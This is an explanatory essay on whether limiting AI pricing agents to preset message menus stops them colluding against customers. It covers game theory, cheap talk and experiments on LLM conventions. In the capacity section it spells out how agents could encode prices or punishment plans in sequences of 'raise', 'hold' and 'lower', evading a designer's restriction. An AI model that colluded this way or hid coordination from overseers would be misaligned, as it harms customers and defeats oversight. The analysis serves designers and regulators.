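# Does Restricting AI Agents to Fixed Message Vocabularies Prevent Collusion?

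## What collusion requires and what a fixed vocabulary restricts

Companies are beginning to let AI agents set prices, bid and trade, as Tran and Yu note in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). These agents are programs that use a large language model to decide what to do. Agents that can message one another may use the channel to collude, which means coordinating where they should compete, at their customers' expense. A designer can try to prevent this by replacing free text with a fixed vocabulary, a short list of preset messages from which the agents must choose.

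Suppose two agents, A and B, sell the same printer cartridge for two different shops. Before setting each day's price, each may send the other one of three words, "raise", "hold" or "lower", or send nothing. Neither can state a figure or make an explicit threat. Whether this restriction keeps their prices down depends on what collusion requires and how much of that messages provide. Economists have worked out these requirements most precisely for prices, so prices are the main example here. The same idea applies to agents that should check each other's work but instead cover for each other.

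### A small pricing game

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. Two sellers have identical products and unit costs. Buyers go to the cheaper seller and split evenly when prices are equal. If the sellers set prices only once, price falls to cost, because at any higher price each seller would gain by undercutting the other by a cent. Pricing at cost is the competitive benchmark here. It is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning that neither seller gains by changing its own price alone.

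Now let A and B meet every day. Say a monopolist would earn 100 a day in this market. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns 50. If A undercuts slightly, it takes almost the whole 100 that day, but B answers by pricing at cost from then on, and both earn nothing afterwards. A's choice turns on how much it values later profit. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1: a profit of 1 tomorrow is worth δ today. Keeping to the high price is worth

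$$50 + 50\delta + 50\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-\delta},$$

and cheating is worth 100. Colluding pays if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, which means δ of at least 1/2. At δ = 0.6 the collusive stream is worth 125, so A keeps to the price. At δ = 0.4 it is worth about 83, and A cheats.

More sellers make this harder. With n of them each gets only a share 1/n of the monopoly profit, while a cheater can still grab all of it for a day, so the condition becomes

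$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Three sellers need a δ of at least 2/3, and ten need at least 0.9. At δ = 0.6, two sellers can hold the monopoly price but three cannot. Unequal market shares also make collusion harder. If B has only 30 percent of the market, it needs a δ of at least 0.7, because it has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards.

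For software that reprices every day these thresholds are easy to clear. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9999, enough on paper for thousands of sellers to collude. Markets with thousands of sellers rarely do, which suggests that patience is not usually the missing ingredient. (The model also leaves out new entrants, swings in demand and differences in cost, all of which tend to make collusion harder.)

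The inequality depends on profits, the number of sellers, their patience and how fast they can react, and a rule about vocabulary changes none of these. But the inequality only shows that a high price *can* last. With δ above 1/2, A and B could indefinitely sustain the monopoly price, a price equal to cost, or any price in between. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) explains that *folk theorems* extend this result to repeated games generally, so any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium a real industry will reach. If messages matter, they do so mostly by helping sellers move from one equilibrium to another.

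### Four requirements

To move to a high price and stay there, A and B need a common target, a shared understanding of punishment, a way to notice cheating, and enough trust to start. Competition authorities use a similar list. According to the European Commission's draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), firms that coordinate must be able to reach a mutual understanding of the terms, monitor departures from them, and deter those departures. Outsiders, such as new competitors or powerful customers, must also be unable to break up the arrangement. This last condition concerns the market rather than the sellers' channel, so we can set it aside.

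The target is the price both sellers aim at, or the division of customers both respect. Sellers can set it by naming a figure in a message. They can also find one without words, and the Commission counts following a market leader's price rises among the easiest ways, though the resulting rise may be smaller. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, models firms that all know a price increase will be at least matched but do not know who should lead or at what price, and their price settles below the best collusive one. "Raise" leaves A and B in roughly that position because it doesn't specify a price. They would have to raise prices in steps and work out from each other's behaviour when to stop. When products are less uniform, it also becomes unclear what counts as compliance. Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would fall within the spirit of the arrangement,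 and sellers could not settle that with a three-word menu.

Punishment is harder to agree on, because the sellers must settle what each will do in circumstances that may never arise. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, describe this as agreement on entire contingent plans, as opposed to a single action. A message can help by spelling out the contingency, such as "if you undercut me, I will price at cost." Cooper and Kühn quote a document from a European case on wood pulp in which Finncell, the joint sales organisation of Finnish producers, undertook to respect the Spanish producer ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere. If Finncell learned of prices below 360 dollars, it would reconsider. The document sets out the target, condition and penalty in two sentences. Sellers restricted to a menu of A and B cannot write a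 conditional threat like this.

Sellers may not need to announce a punishment for it to deter cheating. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, deterrence requires that the penalty cost the cheater more than cheating brings in, and that the other seller have reason to carry it out when the time comes. In the cartridge game, a return to pricing at cost meets both conditions once δ reaches 1/2, since neither seller can do better on its own while the other prices at cost. The Commission's draft treats the prospect of ordinary competition as a sufficient deterrent in most cases and requires no proof of threats or retaliation. The menu therefore removes one way to announce punishment but leaves the sellers able to punish. They may lose the shared expectation of punishment, though whether B should believe an announced threat is a separate question, which belongs to the theory of non-binding messages.

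Noticing cheating is easy when prices are public. When they are not, a seller that finds no customers one day cannot tell bad luck from a secret price cut. Ivaldi and colleagues work through a case in which demand vanishes on any given day with probability μ and each seller sees only its own price and sales. Collusion then requires

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{2(1-\mu)},$$

which is 0.56 when μ is 10 percent and out of reach when μ is 50 percent. Even when collusion survives, the sellers have to fight price wars now and then after a bad day on which nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be free. Delay does damage too. If a cheater can profit for T days before the other reacts, the threshold for two sellers rises from 1/2 to (1/2)^(1/T), or about 0.71 for two days and 0.91 for a week. Messages can fill the gap if sellers report their sales to each other, provided the reports are honest.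 Three words cannot carry sales figures, at least not under their ordinary meanings. But A and B sell online, where each can read the other's price off a web page, and the Commission expects AI and large datasets to make even opaque markets easier to observe. In many of the places where AI sellers operate, a limit on vocabulary will leave monitoring intact.

Trust here means only an expectation that the other seller will go along. Going first costs almost nothing in the cartridge game, but only because sellers there price at cost and have no profit to lose. Where competing sellers make some profit, a seller that raises its price alone loses part of that profit until the other follows. A message such as "raise" could reassure B that A intends to raise its price, so that neither has to go first without knowing what the other plans to do. But the message doesn't commit A to anything, and A might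 have reasons to send it whatever A intends.

### Three kinds of restriction

People use "restricted communication" for at least three different designs, and they do not limit the same thing.

In the A and B case, the channel is a menu of messages whose meanings both sides understand from the start. The designer controls what can be expressed by choosing what goes on the menu. Unless otherwise specified, "fixed vocabulary" means a menu of this kind. Its contents matter more than its length, because a threat needs a conditional entry, which a menu of two could include and a menu of fifty could lack. Cooper and Kühn use the term "limited message space" for such channels, including ones that offer a punishment option.

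Alternatively, a designer can let agents send symbols with no assigned meaning. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) use a channel in which each message is exactly ten numbers of at most three digits each, with no explanation allowed. The agents have no code to start with, so any meaning has to arise from how they use the numbers. If each number can run from 0 to 999, the channel allows 10^30 possible messages, although it may look more restrictive than a menu of English words.

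Finally, a cap on message length lets agents use ordinary language but limits how much they can write. The cap has to be very low before it excludes much of what a cartel would want to say, since "Undercut me and I price at cost" takes seven words.

The designs also differ in how they might fail. Agents given a menu might use its entries in ways the designer did not intend, such as treating "lower" after a price cut as a warning. If the symbols have no assigned meanings, agents must first settle on shared ones. Under a length cap, agents need no new code to collude. Evidence about one design is therefore weak evidence about another.

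### High prices and enforced collusion

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive level, whatever the cause. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) gives the example of firms that persuade a government to impose a price floor, which raises prices without collusion. On Harrington's definition, firms collude when their strategies reward each firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating, and firms adopt such strategies only when they believe the others have too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) adds that the punishment must make deviating unprofitable, so a rival's price cut after a deviation is not enough by itself.

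*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses a broader definition, applying "algorithmic collusion" to supracompetitive prices in general. It cites the argument that consumers are harmed by the prices and not by the strategies that produced them. That is hard to dispute from a customer's point of view, but the cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which two short-sighted firms, with every channel for collusion closed, still reach collusive prices because of how they choose and update their algorithms. Limiting those firms' vocabulary would do nothing, since they were not communicating. The narrower definition is therefore more useful for judging a limit on messages.

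Studies usually report how high prices are with an index:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{\text{average price} - \text{competitive price}}{\text{monopoly price} - \text{competitive price}}.$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In a widely used simulated market that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, products differ slightly, so the competitive price is about 1.473, above the unit cost of 1. The monopoly price is about 1.925, so an average price of 1.70 gives an index of 0.50. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) defines the same measure for profits, with 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the highest joint profit.

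The two versions of the index can diverge. If both sellers in that market charge 1.70, its demand formula puts the profit index at about 0.71, because the first increases above the competitive price bring in most of the extra profit. If both charge 2.20, the price index is 1.6 but the profit index falls to about 0.53, because prices that high drive away too many customers. A very high price index can therefore mean that the sellers have misjudged their market. Neither version shows why prices are at a given level. Tran and Yu note that the index measures an outcome but not whether anyone is enforcing it, so they test for enforcement separately by forcing one agent to cheat.

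### Tacit and explicit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties reach it by exchanging messages about it, and tacit when they reach it without such messages. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that tacit collusion may involve no "collusion" in the legal sense, although its prices can resemble those of an official cartel. American courts look for an agreement, and according to Harrington, claimants who have proved one have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. Harrington concludes that pricing programs that learn to collude without human intervention do not break the main US cartel statute as courts now read it. However, an article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports no consensus on whether existing law covers such cases.

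A limit on messages can therefore remove evidence of collusion without preventing it. Suppose A and B would have fixed the monopoly price through free chat, but with the menu they reach the same price by watching each other. Customers pay the same either way, but the regulator loses the explicit proposals and threats it could have read.

### Prevented, weakened or unchanged

Replacing free chat with a fixed vocabulary may prevent collusion that chat would have supported, weaken or delay it, or leave it unchanged. If the restriction prevents collusion, prices stay near the competitive benchmark and nobody enforces anything higher. If it weakens or delays collusion, the sellers settle on a lower price, fall out more often, or need longer to reach an agreement. Prevention and delay are easy to confuse in a short trial because a price index of 0.1 after twenty days is consistent with both. To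 tell whether the vocabulary made a difference, it also helps to know what the same sellers do with no communication channel, because if they reach the monopoly price in silence, even banning all messages would not have stopped them.

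## When a non-binding message can be believed

Economists call a message like "raise" cheap talk because it binds no one and sending it does not change the payoffs. B knows that A can send "raise" and then cut its price, so B may ignore A's messages altogether.

If B ignores A's messages, A gains nothing by choosing them carefully and may as well send them at random, in which case B is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that every game with cheap talk has one, even when the players have no reason to lie.

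They also think this prediction is absurd for people who share a language. People usually start from the ordinary meaning of what they hear and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, talk can be useless because listeners don't believe it, but not because they don't understand it, as long as the language is rich enough to express what the speaker wants to say.

A fixed vocabulary may not be rich enough, but having fewer messages can sometimes make talk more informative. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing and wants an employer to hire her as a well-paid manager before she reveals it. If she can say only "job 1" or "job 2", there is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right task. Once she can also say "I won't tell you", that equilibrium is no longer plausible.

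### Two tests of credibility

Farrell and Rabin call a message about what a speaker plans to do *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once it thought the listener believed the message. They call the message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message meets both conditions.

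The message "I will price high" fails both tests in a one-round game. The numbers below come from Farrell and Rabin's example of effort in a joint project, with effort levels relabelled as prices. Each cell gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A prices low** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

A earns more by pricing low than by keeping its promise to price high, whether B prices high (8 versus 7) or low (6 versus 5). A therefore prices low whatever B believes, so the message is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because A earns 2 more when B prices high, whether or not A is telling the truth. Even if B believed the promise, it would price low.

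The two tests give different results in a game called the stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope can catch a stag only if both hunt it, while either can catch rabbits alone.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing because if Artemis thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag and does best by hunting stag too, which earns her 9 instead of 8. But even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7.

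Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes the message worthless. Artemis would say "stag" whatever she planned, so Calliope learns nothing from the word. Calliope also needs to be confident that Artemis will hunt stag. If she puts the chance at p, hunting stag is worth 9p to her and hunting rabbits is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), so she should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected, without rebutting it, that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. Farrell had given a better reason in 1988. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his point that it matters whether the speaker chooses her message or her move first. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, her message is only an attempt to influence Calliope. If she speaks before deciding, she has to consider what Calliope now expects, and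 keeping her word may be her best move.

Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, who played stag hunts with similar payoffs. When senders chose a signal before their move, both players took the risky option in 86 percent of pairings, compared with 13 to 21 percent without signals. When senders chose their move first, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction. In a game with the same structure as the one-round pricing table, 79 percent of senders signalled cooperation but only about a tenth of them followed through, so people were evidently willing to send false signals when they stood to gain.

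Aumann's point also has some experimental support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send signals and found that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice. According to Charness, when both players had announced the risky option, they took it 96 percent of the time in a game where they had nothing to gain by misleading each other, and 50 percent of the time in a game where they could gain from it. A message that fails the self-signalling test therefore seems to be weaker but still of some use.

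A menu's contents may also matter. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that a menu containing only statements of intention did no better than silence in their stag hunts, which seems to conflict with Charness's result. When they added a preset message giving a reason to choose the efficient action, the menu worked as well as free-form talk.

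All these players knew each other's payoffs. Self-signalling becomes more important when they do not, as Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, show. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100, but only if both invest. There is a one-in-five chance that firm 1's cost is really 110, in which case it will never invest. Firm 2 then expects at best

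$$\tfrac{4}{5}(10) + \tfrac{1}{5}(-90) = -10$$

from investing, so without talk neither firm invests. Now let firm 1 announce its cost. If firm 2's investment does firm 1 a small harm of 1, a high-cost firm 1 would rather firm 2 stayed out and can admit its cost honestly. A low-cost firm 1 is then believable, and both invest. If firm 2's investment instead brings firm 1 a small benefit of 1, the high-cost firm 1 also claims to have low costs. Its announcement carries no information and nobody invests.

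Sellers who might collude are usually in the second situation. A patient seller and one that is about to undercut both want their rival to price high, so "raise" from A should not help B tell which kind A is. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender prefers more cooperation from the receiver. It also shows that even a tiny cost of sending a message can restore some information, if the cost differs in the right way between types. A designer could therefore make messages more believable by charging agents to send them.

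### Promises to collude

In a repeated game, a promise to price high can at least be self-committing. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing producers telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." They read this as a proposal that both firms restrict output until one cheats, and then go back to competing. The equivalent in the cartridge game is "I will charge the monopoly price as long as you do, and price at cost once you stop." If δ is at least 1/2 and A expects B to follow this plan, A does best by following it too.

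The proposal still isn't self-signalling. If A intends to cheat, it earns almost 100 on the first day if B believes the proposal, and nothing if B prices at cost. Farrell and Rabin note in a footnote that the proposal would pass if punishment left the cheater sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. That can't happen in the cartridge game, because a seller can always earn zero, its competitive profit, by declining to sell. It could happen where competing sellers earn some profit that a price war would destroy. Cooper and Kühn, by contrast, hold that collusion games cannot satisfy the self-signalling test. They drop it and require only that each proposal be self-committing and that the two sellers' proposals be compatible.

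Even this weaker standard rules out many messages. Taken literally, A's message "I will price high" means that A will price high whatever B does. B's best response is to undercut, and A would then have no reason to keep its price up. A self-committing plan for a high price needs a condition and a penalty large enough to deter undercutting.

Cooper and Kühn's two-period pricing game shows how large. Each seller chooses a high, medium or low price in each period. If both price high in the first period, each earns 60, but a seller that undercuts with the medium price earns 114. The second period stands in for all later trade. If both choose the same price there, each earns 120 at high, 90 at medium or 30 at low, and neither gains by switching alone. Two sellers that price high throughout earn 60 + 120 = 180 each. What a cheater earns depends on what the sellers do next:

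| Second-period price after cheating | Cheater's total |
|---|---|
| High | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

Cheating is unprofitable only if the low price follows it. Sellers who can only name first-period prices should therefore fail to sustain high prices. They could sustain them if the menu also included "if you undercut me, we both price low." Threatening the medium price instead should fail, because a seller who cheats still earns 204, compared with 180 for not cheating.

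The prediction assumes that sellers start with no expectations. If A and B both already expect undercutting to end the arrangement, "raise" may be enough, because each will assume that condition without being told. That is fairly likely in the cartridge game, where the punishment is ordinary competition. It is less likely in Cooper and Kühn's game, where the punishment is the worst of three stable outcomes and sellers are unlikely to settle on it by accident. So the case for leaving threats off the menu is stronger in their game than in a market where everyone expects a price cut to start a price war.

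### Forgiveness after cheating

If A threatens to punish B for cheating, carrying out the threat may seem unwise once B has cheated. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that if the punishment hurts both players and they can talk again, one will propose overlooking the offence and the other will accept. Both can foresee this from the start, so the threat doesn't deter cheating.

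The argument is strongest in Cooper and Kühn's game. After a first-period undercut, each seller earns 30 if they carry out the punishment and 120 if they forgive, so sellers who can talk between the periods should agree on the high price. Cheating then earns a seller 234, so first-period collusion should collapse. Sellers with more opportunities to talk should therefore collude less, but in Cooper and Kühn's experiment with real people, they colluded more.

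Renegotiation undermines cooperation much less if the punishment benefits the victim. Farrell and Maskin show this with a repeated game in which two players earn 2 each by cooperating and nothing if both cheat. A lone cheater gets 3 and its victim loses 1. As punishment, the cheater must cooperate for a while as the victim cheats. The victim earns 3 a round during the punishment, so it has no reason to end it early. The cheater accepts the loss because cooperation resumes once the punishment ends, and refusing would start the punishment again. If the players are patient enough, renegotiation rules out none of the outcomes that ordinary threats could support.

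Sellers of identical products find this harder to arrange. To compensate B, A would have to give up sales while B sold at a profit. But whatever fixed price B chose, A could undercut it by a cent and take nearly all of that profit, so the punishment wouldn't hurt A enough. B can avoid this problem by drawing its price at random, so that A doesn't know what price to undercut. Farrell and Maskin calculate that the monopoly price can then survive renegotiation if each seller gets at least about 32 percent of the profit. An even split between A and B can therefore survive, but a 70–30 split can't, however patient they are.

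These results use a fairly weak standard, which requires only that the players never both prefer to jump to another part of the same agreement. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has at least one efficient agreement that meets this standard, provided the players are patient enough. Renegotiation therefore limits which deals sellers can sustain, but seldom rules out cooperation entirely.

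A small menu could hurt colluders here. A and B cannot describe a punishment in which one stands aside while the other prices at random, but they can offer to start again after a price cut by sending "raise". The menu would then leave renegotiation easy while making it harder to agree on punishments that they would not renegotiate away.

### How agents get to an equilibrium

The theory is better at identifying which agreements would last than at explaining how players reach them. Cooper and Kühn note that theorists typically assume players easily coordinate on the necessary plans.

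The standard rules game theorists use to discard implausible equilibria don't help with cheap talk. These rules limit what a listener may conclude from a message that nobody would send in the equilibrium. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that any cheap-talk outcome can arise in an equilibrium where the sender uses every message some of the time, so the rules never apply. The paper proposes looking at how receivers interpret messages instead. Farrell and Rabin reject the idea that talk guarantees an equilibrium at all, let alone the one that is best for the players.

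How AI agents interpret such messages is therefore an empirical question. Language models learn from human text, so they may take "raise" at its ordinary meaning, as people tend to, but understanding the word doesn't mean they will trust it or act on it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether cheap talk makes agents' behaviour more persistent in repeated games. If it does, the cause could be the strategic content of the messages or simply the presence of text, and only experiments that vary the two separately can distinguish them.

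## How much a small set of signals can carry

Each day, A and B can each send one of three words or stay silent. That gives A four options a day, so in three days it can send any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences, enough to identify one of 64 prices. Suppose both sellers number the prices from 0 to 63, starting at $20.00 and going up in steps of 15 cents to $29.45. They treat silence, "raise", "hold" and "lower" as the base-4 digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Then "hold, raise, hold" stands for 2 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 2 = 38, which is $25.70.

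With K options and T rounds there are K^T sequences, so picking out one of P prices takes

$$T \ge \frac{\log P}{\log K}$$

rounds. Four options cover 1,024 prices in five days. If the designer cuts the menu to a single word, the sellers can still choose between sending it and staying silent, and ten days are enough. Capacity falls to zero only when the agents have no choice left at all. A shorter menu therefore mostly costs colluders time, and for software that exchanges messages every minute it costs them minutes. Limiting the number of messages is more effective: an agent that may send one message from four options, once, can never distinguish more than four prices.

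Two days of messages could also identify one threatened punishment plan from a list of 16, if A and B both already had the list.

### How arbitrary signals get their meaning

B will charge 25.70 dollars after "hold, raise, hold" only if B uses the same numbering as A. If B numbers the prices from the top down, B will charge 23.75 dollars instead, which looks like an undercut to A. There are 64!, or about 10^89, ways to match 64 sequences to 64 prices, and without free text the sellers have to agree on one some other way.

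The philosopher David Lewis studied this problem in *Convention* (1969) using what are now called signalling games. In one example, a sexton sees whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and hangs lanterns in a church tower. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns and decides which warning to give. Both men want the warning to be correct. They can use one lantern for land and two for sea, or the reverse. Under either arrangement, neither man gains by changing his habit alone, and the lanterns mean "land" or "sea" only because of how the two men use them.

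Repetition can produce such an arrangement without any discussion. Suppose the two men play every night, choosing at random at first and then favoring whatever worked before. One night the troops come by land, the sexton happens to hang one lantern, and Revere happens to warn of a land attack. Each is now a little more likely to make the same choice again, which makes another success more likely, and over time their choices become a code. They can also settle on an imperfect code. With three routes and three signals, the sexton might use one signal for two of the routes and the other two signals interchangeably for the third. Revere then sometimes guesses wrong, but neither man can get better results by changing only his own choices.

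This kind of learning requires players who want the same outcome and can tell whether they reached it. Sellers only partly meet these conditions. A and B both prefer a shared high price to competition, but each would like the other's price to be slightly higher than its own. While they are still learning the code, neither can easily tell a misunderstanding from cheating.

### Why a longer menu may add nothing

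Conflicting interests also limit what sellers can tell each other once they share a language. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows a figure that the listener doesn't and wants the listener to act on a slightly different one.

Suppose A knows this month's demand and B doesn't. B knows only that its best price is between 20 and 30 dollars, with every price in that range equally likely. A would like B to charge 50 cents more than B's best price, because some of B's customers would then switch to A. If B believed the exact prices A reported, A would overstate them by 50 cents. B would expect this and subtract 50 cents, A would add more, and B would soon learn nothing from the reports.

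B can still believe A about rough ranges. Rescale the prices to run from 0 to 1, so that A's bias, b, is 1/20. Both sellers' losses grow with the square of the distance between B's price and the price they want. Say A calls demand "weak" when B's best price is below some cut-off c, and "strong" otherwise. B answers with the middle of the range it has heard, which is c/2 for "weak" and (1 + c)/2 for "strong". When B's best price is exactly c, A must be indifferent between the two words, so the price A wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between B's two answers:

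$$c + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{1+c}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad c = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

Here c is 0.4, or 24 dollars. B charges 22 dollars after "weak" and 27 after "strong". If B's best price is 23 dollars, A would like B to charge 23.50. But exaggerating by saying "strong" would push B to 27, which is worse for A than 22, so A truthfully says "weak".

With more words, the same reasoning makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The lowest range has a positive length only if

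$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The cut-offs are about 21.33 and 24.67 dollars. B would learn no more about demand from a menu of fifty words than from a menu of three. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) proves that the number of ranges stays bounded even when the speaker may send any message.

| A's bias | Most messages that can carry distinct information |
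|---|---|
| 2.50 dollars | 1 (nothing is conveyed) |
| 1 dollar | 2 |
| 50 cents | 3 |
| 10 cents | 7 |
| 1 cent | 22 |

The early messages also do most of the work. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, give a formula for the listener's average loss from imperfect communication, which is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With a bias of 50 cents, B's loss is 0.083 if it learns nothing, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. Cutting the menu from fifty words to two would therefore take away rather little of what A could credibly tell B. (These figures assume the sellers reach the most informative equilibrium. Babbling remains possible too.)

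The limit of three applies to a single message on a single subject, sent over a reliable channel, and changing any of these conditions can let the speaker convey more. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that a channel that sometimes garbles messages can convey more than a perfect one. With a bias of 1/10, a perfect channel supports two ranges. If the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one, it can support three, and the listener's average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. This happens because a listener who hears a low report allows for the chance of an error and acts on a somewhat higher figure. The speaker wanted a higher figure, and so has less reason to exaggerate. The gain is small, but a designer can't assume that adding random errors makes a channel less informative. Several rounds of two-way talk can also convey more than a single message does, as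 Blume and colleagues note in discussing earlier work by Krishna and Morgan.

Comparisons can be believable even when claims about a single quantity are not. If A only wanted B's price to be as high as possible, no menu, however long, would help B learn about demand in one city. But if they sell in two cities and A gains equally from a higher price in either, A has no reason to lie about which city has stronger demand, and a menu containing only the two cities' names is enough. Wolitzky gives a similar example of a salesperson with two goods who cares only about making a sale. Saying truthfully which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. This kind of honesty can fail if A cares even slightly more about one city, because A may then name that city whatever the demand.

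### Catching a secret price cut with one word

Sellers who cannot see each other's prices can look for cheating by comparing their sales, and they may not need exact figures.

Suppose A and B now sell by private quotation. Each day, each seller reports whether its sales were "high" or "low" compared with their usual level, and the two reports are equally likely. When both keep to the agreed price, swings in demand affect them together, so their reports agree on 90 percent of days. A can earn an extra 20 on any day by secretly offering discounts. Most of the extra buyers would not have bought from B, so B's chance of a low day rises only from 50 to 55 percent. But A's sales then depend mainly on who happened to ask for a discount, so A can no longer use them to predict B's.

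| | A keeps to the price | A undercuts secretly |
|---|---|---|
| B has a low day | 50% | 55% |
| The reports disagree | 10% | at least 45% |

B would struggle to detect A's cheating from B's own sales alone. In a 30-day month, B expects 15 low days if A is honest and 16.5 if A cheats every day, a difference easily lost in ordinary variation. Comparing their reports reveals much more, and A can't avoid detection by lying. If A has kept to the price, a truthful report is the most likely to match B's. If A has undercut the price, its best option is to report "low" every day, which still fails to match B's report on 45 percent of days.

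Now suppose the sellers permanently price at cost after the first disagreement. Each earns 50 a day until then, so if they are very patient, the arrangement is worth about 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500 to each. Undercutting for a day lowers the arrangement's chance of surviving from 90 to 55 percent, which costs A 0.35 × 500 = 175 in expected later profit, far more than the 20 it gains. If there were no reports and B reacted to its own low days instead, the arrangement would be worth only about 100. Undercutting would then reduce A's expected later profit by just 5, less than the 20 it gains, so A would undercut.

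This is a simplified version of a mechanism that the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna analysed in 2016, in a model where firms can't see their rivals' prices or sales. The mechanism depends on how closely the firms' sales move together. If A's and B's good days were unrelated even at equal prices, their reports would match half the time whatever A did, and a richer vocabulary for describing sales wouldn't help.

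In the example, honest sellers disagree by chance once every ten days on average and then stop colluding. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, shows that sellers can reduce the cost of deterring cheating by holding back their reports. A and B could wait until the end of each month, exchange all 30 reports, and start a price war only if at least eight pairs disagree. Honest sellers would reach eight disagreements in about 0.8 percent of months, or less than once every ten years on average. If one seller undercut every day, they would reach eight in about 99 percent of months.

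Under this rule, even a single day's cheating loses money on average. It raises the chance of a price war by only about half a percentage point, but at a daily discount factor of 0.9999 the arrangement is now worth about 139,000 to each seller, so A would gain 20 at an expected cost of roughly 750. A month of "high" and "low" reports takes 15 messages from a menu with four options.

Compte proves that two sellers in this kind of game can almost always come close to an efficient outcome, where neither could earn more without the other earning less. For three or more sellers, he proves a folk theorem in which the threat is a return to ordinary competition. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, also construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, with secret price cutting as their leading example. They say their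 results support the conventional view that communication facilitates collusion. But these proofs show only that suitable arrangements exist, and sellers would still need to agree in advance on what a mismatch means and what happens after it.

Actual cartels have often wanted more detail than one-word reports provide. Members of the lysine cartel in the 1990s telephoned or mailed their sales volumes to an employee of Ajinomoto, one of the producers, who compiled them into scorecards. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. One-word reports could replace the scorecards for detecting cheating, but not for calculating how much each company had to buy, because that depended on how much each had sold.

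### Shared names among language models

Whether AI agents can develop the conventions they would need depends partly on how they learn from one another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a simple test of this with four language models released in 2023 and 2024. In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each picked one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five rounds in its prompt, including both players' choices and its own score, but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

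The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. Groups running three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, counted across the whole population, while those running Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The agents' behaviour was close to the learning process in the lantern example. In a two-letter version, agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch.

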